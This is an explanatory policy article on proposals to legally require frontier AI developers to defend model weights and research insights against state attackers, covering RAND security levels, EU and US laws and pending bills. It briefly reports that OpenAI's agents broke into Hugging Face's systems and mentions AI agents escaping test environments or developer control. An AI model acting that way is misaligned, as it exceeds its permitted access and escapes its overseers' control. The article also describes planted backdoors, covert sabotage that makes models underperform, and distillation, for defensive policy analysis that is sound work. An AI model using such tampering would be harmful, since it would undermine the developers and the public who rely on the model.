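# Proposals to legally require frontier AI developers to defend against state attackers

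## What state-level security means and what is being proposed

Some think tanks, national-security writers and AI safety researchers want the law to require companies that train the most advanced AI models to be secure enough to resist theft or tampering by the most capable states. Companies that fell short would face penalties.

"Frontier developers" are companies whose AI models are at or near the most capable level of the day, and a "mandate" here is a legal requirement that they defend against state attackers. Commercial firms already guard their secrets against rivals and criminals, but they seldom plan for a foreign intelligence service that has made them a priority target. Arnold (2025) wrote in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that Chinese intelligence services were very likely already targeting American AI labs, and warned that secure data centres and protected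 supply chains take years to build.

### What an attacker could take or change

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and they hold what it has learned. Training a model costs far more than using it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) that gave the debate most of its vocabulary, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent for every 750 words or so, according to the estimate the report used.

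Ordinary customers send requests over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and return its answers, so they never have access to the weights. This lets the developer monitor traffic, refuse requests and close accounts. Someone who has copied the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer can't see how it is used. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that monitoring then stops mattering, and that a thief can also remove the model's trained refusals with a little more training. According to RAND, the thief needs only two other things to run the model, which are computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), and the weights themselves may reveal the architecture. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy. The *International AI Safety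 Report 2026* (2026) compares the danger to that of models whose weights are published deliberately, but potentially without any of the mitigations.

The line between using a model and copying it is not always clear. A customer can ask a model many questions and train an imitation on the answers, a technique called distillation. RAND lists this among the 38 attack methods it catalogued.

A second target is the knowledge of how to build such models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Such insights are a large part of why AI gets cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. One of the report's examples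 is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training. Learning this technique before its publication would not have given a state a model to run, but the state could have used it to improve every language model it trained from then on.

Stolen weights can be used immediately, but stolen insights are of little use to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply them. Insights are also much harder to guard, because they are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore drew up separate security levels for insights, and they note that a company might reasonably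 protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second. A statute that required "level four" without naming the asset would leave open whether insights must meet it too.

An attacker who tampers with a model changes it and leaves it in place. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, gives the example of a foreign adversary that plants a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a chosen signal sets off) for use in wartime. The backdoor would not hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has less reason to look for it. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) described a slower kind of sabotage that makes a model underperform, wastes a developer's resources and is very hard to detect. She also argued that the motive for it would grow if China drew level with the United States, since a rival with little left to steal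 can still gain by slowing its competitor down.

### RAND's attackers and defences

"Secure" means little unless the attacker is specified. The 2024 report sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also has everything in SL1 to SL3. The table gives RAND's rough upper limit for each class, a typical attacker, and one of the measures RAND lists at the matching level.

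| Attacker class | Size of operation | Example of attacker | Matching level, with one measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | SL1: multifactor authentication |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A freelance criminal hacker looking for easy targets | SL2: weights kept on servers, never on laptops |
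| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with access | A disgruntled researcher | SL3: staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with mixed skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine job | SL4: hardware that caps how fast data can leave the weight store |
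| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A leading state pursuing one of its few most important targets | SL5: weights stored on a completely isolated network |

RAND based the levels on interviews with about thirty specialists from national-security agencies, the security industry and the AI companies. The specialists rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of the 38 attack methods would be for each class of attacker. RAND then assigned each defensive measure to the lowest level whose matching attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks. By these ratings, eight methods are likely infeasible for anyone below OC4, so a company worried only about criminals and its own staff could leave them out of its plans.

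The scale has two limits that matter for legislation. First, RAND defined the classes by resources, and the labels are only illustrations. Even a capable hacker group counts as OC2 when its attack is untargeted or low-priority, so the word "state" in a proposal does not show which class its writer means. Second, the 2024 levels cover only the theft of weights. RAND left out insights, tampering and attacks that take a system out of service. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from an industry task force, extends the top level to insights and tampering, including poisoned training data, so people may use "SL5" to mean different protections.

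RAND does not say which level any given model needs, and companies do not publish the level they have reached. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated, from her own dealings with frontier labs, that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4.

### From SL4 to SL5

SL4 and SL5 are both "state-level" security, but the gap between them is large. An OC5 operation has about ten times the people and a hundred times the money of an OC4 operation, and it draws on access that a state has built up over decades. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. An SL4 mandate would require a company to withstand a foreign intelligence service's routine operations, while an SL5 mandate would require it to withstand the same state's top-priority operations.

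The kinds of defence also change. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes four independent layers of security, so that the weights stay safe if one fails, and compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest US government baseline for cloud services that handle unclassified data. The SL5 benchmark includes eight layers and protection equivalent to that given to Top Secret compartmented intelligence. At SL5, the weights also sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for copies in use for customers.

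That exception causes much of the difficulty. In the talk *The AI Security Landscape*, one of the RAND report's authors said that engineers can develop a centrifuge for a weapons programme in an isolated place, whereas an AI company wants the whole world to connect to its product. RAND thought that serving customers at SL5 needed further research, and Thiergart left open whether a company could do it at all.

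In 2024 RAND said that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart likewise thinks that SL5, unlike SL4 and below, requires industry and government to build it together. SL5 is also defined more cautiously than SL4. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. Some of RAND's specialists believed the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

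Defences that stop "most" operations may still let a state in, because it can try again. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's defences stop 95 of every 100 OC4 operations and a state mounts ten independent operations. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. RAND similarly cautions that its feasibility ratings describe a single operation.

Public statements often blur these levels. Arnold refers to "determined nation-state actors", which could mean either SL4 or SL5. The task force behind the SL5 draft uses "nation-state-level security" to mean SL5. Anthropic's security standard for its more dangerous models, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covered state-sponsored programmes only if they used "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". The company expected to need a higher standard later against theft by "state-level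 adversaries". A reader who saw only that the standard covered state-sponsored attackers could easily mistake it for SL4, which is meant to stop the targeted operations that the standard left out.

### Two ways to write the standard

A law can also set either a prescriptive or an outcome-based standard. A prescriptive standard names the controls that a company must install. The SL5 draft, which is not binding, is of this type. For example, it calls for two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, on every link between secure sites. An inspector can see whether they are installed. An outcome-based standard names the result and leaves the method to the company. Anthropic's own policy used this type of standard, testing whether the company's measures made it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The company can change its methods as attacks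 change, but somebody has to judge whether it is "highly protected". The 2025 evaluation criticized Anthropic for giving no quantitative threshold for that judgment.

RAND warned that a company can follow a very flexible framework faithfully and remain insecure, while a very prescriptive one can draw its attention away from its own weak points towards a fixed list. RAND's scale combines the two approaches. Each level is defined by an outcome (an attacker of a certain class will probably fail), and its benchmark lists measures. RAND offered those lists as guidance, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. A legislator who wanted to use the scale would have to decide whether to enact the outcomes or the measures. A separate RAND study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors found that such regimes also depend on capable institutions, verification and enforcement.

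### The positions

Most of the disagreement is about who should set the standard, and what should happen to a company that does not meet it.

- Supporters of a binding statute want legislators to write a security standard into law and penalise any developer within its scope that falls short.
- Others would pair duties with government help of the kind IFP lists, such as staff screening, threat intelligence and test attacks by the government's own hackers.
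- Supporters of contract conditions would have government agencies buy AI only from developers that meet the standard.
- Those who favour liability, insurance and disclosure would let each developer choose its defences, make it pay if they fail, and require it to reveal enough for insurers and the public to judge the risk.
- Opponents of any mandate prefer voluntary measures, such as the standards against distillation that a House bill of October 2026, described in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, would have a federal standards agency develop with industry.
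- Advocates of a state-run project would have the government itself take charge of the most advanced AI development, under its own security rules.

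## What laws and pending bills already require

None of the main AI laws in the European Union or the American states requires developers to withstand state attackers. Most mention the security of model weights, but they either let the developer decide how strong it should be or use a general word such as "adequate". The FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill in the US House in 2026, takes much the same approach.

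A law can require a developer to protect its model weights, publish how it protects them, or submit its models for testing. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon does not show whether a spy could copy the model, so even a strict testing law may not improve security. If a law lets a developer set its own security standard, the developer can choose one that would not stop a foreign intelligence service.

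| Instrument | Status | What it requires on security | Who decides how strong the security must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | "Adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable models | The developer, subject to EU regulators |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | A security goal, with measures to meet it | The developer, within the code's terms |
| California SB 53 | In force | A published framework that covers weight security | The developer |
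| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Much the same as California | The developer; a state agency can make some rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved 2026 | Much the same, plus an outside audit | The developer |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed June 2026 | Nothing binding on developers | No one |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | A published framework that covers weight security | The developer, subject to federal rules |
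| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee, September 2026 | The same, plus outside assessment of the largest developers | The developer, subject to federal minimums |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill | Testing only | No one |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced November 2026 | Testing before release | No one |
| Cantwell framework | Proposal, October 2026 | Testing, audits and incident reports | No one, for weights |
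| OpenAI's blueprint | Proposal, June 2026 | Protections for unreleased weights | Unstated |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft, 2026 | Testing, safety plans and outside evaluators | No one, for weights |

### Laws already enacted

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act has the strictest wording in force. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This goes further than requiring them to publish a security policy. But the Act does not specify which attackers developers must defend against, so it is unclear whether "adequate" protection must stop a criminal gang or an intelligence agency.

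A voluntary code of practice offers guidance on how developers can meet their obligations under the Act, and it demands extensive cybersecurity measures (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Its security chapter has each signatory set a goal that identifies the attackers its defences should stop. The final text names non-state outsiders and insiders, and adds any other attackers the company expects. The named attackers go up to about OC3 on RAND's scale. A regulator could argue that every frontier developer should now expect state attackers too, given warnings like Arnold's about Chinese intelligence services. But each signatory writes its own goal, and a company that has not signed the code may try to show in some other way that its security is adequate.

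The American state laws are mostly about disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, which has to cover the cybersecurity of unreleased weights. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the transparency provisions of New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as substantially identical.

Bullock, a legal researcher, approves of California's light-touch approach but notes that a company can comply by publishing a document that covers every required heading with almost no content. He cites xAI, which described its practices in cursory terms, and thinks California has no realistic way to make it write more. Similarly, a developer could comply by stating that it defends its model weights only against criminals, not states, and then doing so.

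New York and Illinois add a little. New York's financial regulator can make some rules under the RAISE Act, but Bullock doubts it could closely regulate Californian software companies. Illinois requires an outside audit, but the developer pays the auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete for customers by being lenient.

California's legislature came closer to requiring defenses against state attackers in 2024, when it passed SB 1047. The bill would have required reasonable protections for a model, appropriate to its risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled and well-funded hacking groups, many of which work for governments. A court would still have had to decide what was reasonable against such a group, so the bill was not an SL4 mandate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53, by the same state senator, did not repeat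 the phrase. The veto is weak evidence of opposition to the security clause, because much of the controversy was over other provisions, such as a duty to be able to shut a model down.

Weight protection itself is not controversial. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals, covering the EU code, six US state bills, a voluntary pledge that AI companies signed in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. All except Anthropic's proposal include security measures such as protecting weights from unauthorised access.

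### What presidents have ordered

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring the developers of the largest models to tell the Commerce Department who held the weights and what physical and digital defences protected them. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. It set no minimum standard for those defences, so a company with weak ones could comply by describing them accurately. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

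In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule for advanced AI chips. It set security conditions for some permissions to obtain chips in large numbers, and it restricted exports of the weights of the most capable unpublished models. The security conditions applied only to companies that wanted those permissions. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

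Trump issued his main order on the subject, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and officials had discussed a licensing system like the one for new drugs. The order instead tells agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The agencies have not published the framework.

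According to Bullock, the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, leads the programme and evaluates models' offensive hacking abilities. A developer that takes part may therefore learn how much damage its model could do if stolen, but it takes on no duty to protect the model better.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main House proposal began as the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June 2026 as a discussion draft, which lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The draft was nearly 270 pages long, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

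The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* shows that little of the draft concerned model weights. Large developers would have had to cover weight security in a published framework. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing and standards body, would have written voluntary standards on threats such as tampering. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would have reported on whether existing protections for weights were sufficient.

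The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July that contains the core of an earlier draft, would require large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework would have to include information on how the developer secures nonpublic weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer". This requirement covers tampering as well as theft, but it does not cover algorithmic insights or specify a class of attacker. A developer that breaks its framework would face fines of up to $1 million a day.

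The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for these frameworks. An official could try to use this power to add an attacker class such as OC4 to the requirements. It is uncertain whether a court would allow this, because the power concerns what a framework must contain and the bill never mentions state attackers. Bullock, writing about similar powers in the June draft, warns that courts have recently been sceptical of agencies that claim broad authority from general wording.

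The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. The legal test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make or release a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

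An assessor could probably count the theft of weights, since the definition covers how a developer stores a model as well as how it uses one. But the assessor would have to show how the theft could lead to such an incident. A state that stole a model only to catch up with American developers would not cause the kind of harm the bill defines.

It is unclear how much force the assessor's advice would have. Bullock criticised the June draft for not specifying what happens when an assessor finds the safeguards inadequate. The July bill would require the developer to reply within 14 days with the steps it has taken or intends to take, and would fine it for failing to reply. The bill does not clearly penalise a developer that replies but promises too little.

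The bill becomes much stronger if the danger is imminent. The Commerce Secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, and could keep a restriction in place until the company adopted "specified safeguards or security measures". Violating such an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

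This is the closest any of these bills comes to letting the government dictate security, but it is designed for emergencies. A provisional order generally lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary finds again that the risk is imminent and renews it. Secure data centres take years to build, so an official who wanted to require them this way would have to keep showing that a catastrophe was imminent throughout construction.

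The developer must report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that someone has gained unauthorised access to the weights, altered them or copied them out.

The bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting for AI developers. That list does not include security measures, so a state might still be able to require a given level of security.

The FRONTIER Act was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, had hoped for a committee vote that month. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that he also wanted to add wording on containing AI systems, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Senators left for the pre-election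 recess in October without advancing a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A few other measures deal with security more directly. S.5616, a bill before the U.S. Congress, has a section on cybersecurity standards for covered frontier developers. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 addresses security through Pentagon contracts. A bill that ExecutiveGov (2025) described would have the NSA write a playbook of AI security guidance. The House Science Committee's version of H.R. 9363 provides for the "voluntary adoption" of standards.

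### Testing bills and the companies' own proposals

Several bills would put strong pressure on developers without regulating their defences. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would ban the release of any covered model whose developer did not take part in Energy Department testing, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Its sponsors, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, had foreign states in mind, since the tests would examine the chance of an adversary turning a model into a weapon.

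Yet the bill would require developers to hand over source code and weights on request without setting any standard for how they guard them. It could even add to the risk of theft, because each extra copy of the weights is another target, although the Energy Department has long experience with national security research.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would have the NSA test AI models before release. Developers would have to give the agency access to a model and information about its training. The NSA would then have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline.

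Recommendations might address security, but MeriTalk's account of the reviews covers only what models can do. The reviews could also come too late to prevent theft, because weights exist before release and a developer may use a model internally for some time before the NSA sees it.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October 2026. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, with continuous testing and independent audits. The risks it covers include AI agents that escape from secure test environments. MeriTalk's article on the framework mentions no duty to protect model weights from theft.

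OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) addresses model weights more directly than most of these lawmakers have. It proposes that federal law make companies "implement cybersecurity and insider-threat protections to secure unreleased model weights". It also proposes periodic outside assessments, which would initially cover the security of frontier models, among other subjects. The proposal doesn't say which attackers companies must defend against or what security level they must reach, so a company at SL2 or SL3 could claim to comply.

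The blueprint also asks Congress to override state laws on the same risks. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) warns that this could happen before the federal methods and assessors exist. Developers would then be free of even the modest state disclosure duties on weight security, and nothing would yet have replaced them.

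Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, lists requirements for testing, published safety plans, regular outside evaluation and incident reports, but no duty to secure model weights. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only over a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. CSIS had already called the lack of security measures in an earlier Anthropic proposal surprising, given how valuable weights are to developers.

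### Powers the government already has

A president could try to impose security standards without a new statute by using export controls, the Defense Production Act or emergency economic powers, but all of them are poorly suited to the purpose.

The administration has already used export controls against a frontier developer. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, it prohibited Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. According to CSIS, the directive also covered Mythos. Bullock writes that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw public access altogether. He calls the result a de facto licensing regime, imposed on potentially questionable legal authority and without due process.

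The episode shows that officials can stop a release within days, but export controls do not directly require a company to build better defences. They govern the transfers a company chooses to make, not theft. Officials could use them indirectly by granting licences only to companies with strong security, as the January 2025 rule did for chips. That might give officials considerable leverage, because frontier developers sell abroad and employ foreign nationals, but a company could challenge the requirement in court.

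The Defense Production Act is better suited to gathering information, which is how Biden used it, than to setting security rules. It also lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other business, so an official might try to place an order for a model on condition that the developer keep it under strict security. Using the Act to prescribe how a company guards a commercial product would require a much broader reading of the law, and most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them.

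The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A president could use it against a foreign company that bought stolen weights. It gives a president little power over a developer's choices about its own networks and staff, because those usually involve no such transaction.

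Some of the proposals before Congress would narrow these options. Under the FRONTIER Act, any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders. Officials could still try to act on other grounds, but the bill does not specify whether keeping weights away from a foreign intelligence service would qualify as one. Anthropic's draft would bar every agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model.

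## The case for a binding statutory standard

Supporters of a binding standard think that companies will not build defenses against state attackers until a law requires it, and no law clearly does so yet.

1. A stolen model harms the public more than it harms the company that built it, so the company spends too little on guarding it. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, writes that companies experience "only a fraction of the potential harm".
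2. The companies are racing each other, and one that slows down alone to improve its security loses ground. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls this "a tragedy of the commons problem" in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.
3. Secure chips, secure data centres and security clearances take years. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, writes in *Why Security Comes First* (2025) that they take "more time than the gap between AI model generations".
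4. The law should therefore hold every frontier developer to the same standard, and should do so before models are dangerous enough to need it.

Nevo, Aschenbrenner and Brundage supply the premises but do not call for a statute in these works. The fourth step, calling for one, comes mainly from a 2024 plan written for the State Department.

### The harm to the public

When a decision imposes costs on outsiders, economists call those costs externalities. Suppose a security measure costs $400 million and lowers the chance of theft by ten percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $20 billion, the measure is worth $100 million to the company and $2.1 billion to society. A company that considers only its own losses won't buy it.

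Brundage adds that a company may not bear even its own share of the loss. A company with weak security may never discover the theft. If it does, it may not disclose the theft, so customers and investors cannot react.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compares AI with the chemical and nuclear industries, where regulators imposed security rules because they believed that market forces alone would not produce enough protection. The comparison is weaker because, as the study acknowledges, there is little precedent for a private AI company's security lapse causing serious public harm. The $20 billion in the illustration is a placeholder for a figure that nobody has measured.

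The figure also depends on the model. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4's weights, without the methods behind them, would not help China much. He mainly feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because a state far behind could use it to catch up quickly. By this reasoning, the case for a strict duty is strong for a few models and weak for most others.

### The race

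*Implications of the AI security gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that state-proof security would greatly slow research, including safety research. Aschenbrenner supposes a slowdown of 10 percent. A lab that accepted a slowdown alone would fall behind its rivals, but if every American lab accepted the same one, none would lose ground to another. This is the main reason to prefer a law to voluntary promises, which a lab can't rely on its rivals to keep.

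A company that would like to spend more on security should welcome a rule that binds its competitors. OpenAI's request for a federal duty to secure unreleased weights is consistent with this motive. But OpenAI paired it with a request to override state laws, so it is also consistent with a wish to avoid state regulation.

Even a rule that applied to every American lab would slow them all, and it would not bind Chinese labs. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could give foreign competitors an advantage. Aschenbrenner replies that the United States is better off advancing at 90 percent speed and keeping the results than at full speed and having everything stolen.

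Aschenbrenner's comparison assumes that weak security leaks everything and strong security leaks nothing. He reports evidence against the second assumption in the same chapter. A security specialist told him that China would still probably get the weights if they were its top priority, even after an all-out private effort, and that only something close to a government project could bring the chance below 10 percent. If the specialist is right, a mandate on private companies could incur the 10 percent loss and still fail against an OC5 operation. The comparison works better for ordinary economic espionage, which Aschenbrenner thinks private companies could probably withstand.

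### The years it takes

RAND wrote in 2024 that, if AI advanced rapidly, sufficient security would require investments "starting today". Aschenbrenner says the work takes time because it requires new hardware, a very different design for the chip clusters that train models, and several rounds of trial and error. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said her task force of about 40 people aimed to give American labs the option of reaching SL5 within three years.

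Brundage contrasts this with research on making models safe. A reasonably safe AI system can help researchers make its successor safer, so part of that work may speed up as models improve. Building a data centre or clearing an employee is harder to speed up. He hopes the experts are too pessimistic, as some were in 2020 about how long COVID vaccines would take, but he admits he has no very solid basis for this hope.

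Aschenbrenner argues that a developer that starts late on security must either press ahead with a model that a foreign state can steal or wait for its defences and risk losing its lead. He also expects the government to impose a security crackdown eventually, and thinks labs would lose less time by improving in stages than by starting from nothing.

All this shows that somebody should start early, but not that the law should force companies to do so. Nevo, who agrees about the delay, wants the government to develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to require them, reward their use or leave them voluntary. He argues that this would not in itself slow AI progress. The case for an early legal duty therefore depends on the claim that companies' incentives will not lead them to start the slow work on their own.

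### Do developers already have reason enough?

One objection to a binding standard is that developers don't need a law to make them protect their weights and research secrets, which are among their most valuable property. Mitch and colleagues make a version of this argument. Several labs have published frameworks that promise stronger safeguards as models become more capable, and many have the money and expertise to keep those promises. Some have acted on them, including Google, which tightened its security after finding that a version of its Gemini model was approaching the point where it could help users carry out damaging cyberattacks.

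Opponents of a binding standard can find a good example in Aschenbrenner, though he uses it to show that labs could protect their secrets better. People at quantitative trading firms told him that an hour's conversation could give away enough to wipe out a firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. Companies can evidently protect valuable knowledge when their profits depend on it.

The spies a trading firm faces are competitors, and a competitor that learns its strategy takes its profits, whereas an intelligence service that uses a stolen model to plan cyberattacks takes no customers from the developer. Developers still have some commercial reason to guard against state theft, because a Chinese company could hurt them directly by selling a cheaper product built on stolen weights. The developer's interest and the public's differ most over sabotage meant for wartime, such as IFP's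 example of a planted backdoor.

Companies' commitments are consistent with this gap. Nevo, who grants that companies have strong incentives to protect their property, examined the commitments that two of them had published by 2025. For models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, Google DeepMind planned only SL2, one level below the defences meant to stop criminal syndicates. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a later Substack essay, still found that companies were generally not specific about how they would secure their higher-risk models.

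Weak security does not prove weak incentives, however. RAND called SL5 impossible in 2024, so no incentive could have produced it then. Whether labs adopt cheap, well-known measures is a fairer test of their incentives. Aschenbrenner wrote that most leading American labs had refused even basic steps if they had any cost, and Mitch and colleagues cite former employees who described a lax approach driven by fear of slowing down. These claims rest on testimony, some of it from people who had left on bad terms or were arguing for a position, and the labs do not publish the security levels that would confirm or refute it.

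The reply that companies already have commercial reasons to protect their models is strongest when a mandate covers only rivals and ordinary criminals, whose thefts would hurt the company itself. It is much weaker when a mandate requires SL4 or above, or protection from tampering. Even there, a statute is only one way to close the gap, because a liability rule that made the company pay for the public's losses would also change the calculation in the illustration.

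### Who asks for what

Aschenbrenner wants a crash security programme in which the government provides powers and knowledge that companies lack. His measures for the highest level of security include data centres with no outside connections, researchers working in rooms built for classified material, and constant test attacks by the NSA or a similar body. He considers protecting research methods more urgent than protecting model weights. In 2024 he predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, but outsiders can hardly check the prediction because a lab may not notice that a rival state has copied its ideas.

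Brundage asks only that governments, civil society and the public put strong pressure on the companies together, so that no company suffers for moving first. He left open what form the pressure should take, but he hoped that the incoming Trump administration would make security one of its highest priorities.

Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) ask for binding law in their plan *Defense in Depth*. They warn that an adversary could steal the most advanced systems from poorly defended labs and turn them against the United States. Their company, Gladstone AI, wrote the plan for the State Department after thirteen months of work and conversations with more than two hundred people in government and industry, but the plan does not represent the department's views.

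Under the plan, the executive branch would impose interim safeguards on developers for the first one to three years, because ordinary policymaking could be "overtaken by events". Congress would then create a permanent regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to write rules and license AI development. Developers would also face civil and criminal liability. A licence is a stronger tool than a fine because a company without one cannot lawfully go ahead.

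Harris and colleagues set their example thresholds by "breakout time", meaning how long someone would need to train a model equal to the best available. Their example regime aims to keep this time to at least 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. Stealing a model avoids the training, so a theft could cut this time to almost nothing. The rest of the plan therefore depends on strong security, but the plan's summary does not specify what class of attacker a licensed company would have to withstand.

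Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes gradually tightening four duties that governments had begun to place on developers of the largest models: to notify the government before a large training run, describe their security, report large data centres, and share safety test results. Notification could become a requirement for official approval before training, and the security reports could become a codified standard that gets stricter as models become more capable. Belfield suggests RAND's security levels as a yardstick and expects companies to need help from intelligence agencies at SL4 and SL5.

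He would enforce the scheme through access to chips. Only companies that accepted oversight could assemble the large concentrations of advanced chips that frontier training requires. A rich company might treat a fine as a cost of business, but it cannot train a frontier model without the chips.

This route lost its American starting point when President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order, though the published frameworks in the FRONTIER Act could replace it. Timing is also a problem. Defences take a long time to build, so if the law tightens only when models become dangerous, companies will begin too late. A phased statute would have to announce its later levels years in advance, so that a company designing a data centre knew what the building would have to withstand.

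### RAND's model statute

The most detailed design for a mandate is a hypothetical regime that Mitch and colleagues call SAFE-AI (Securing Advanced Frontier Environment—AI). They drew on case studies of existing American security regimes and 17 interviews. They present it as one of four options, alongside milder ones such as security conditions for developers that supply federal agencies, and do not recommend it over the others. In their view, the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers think AI could become.

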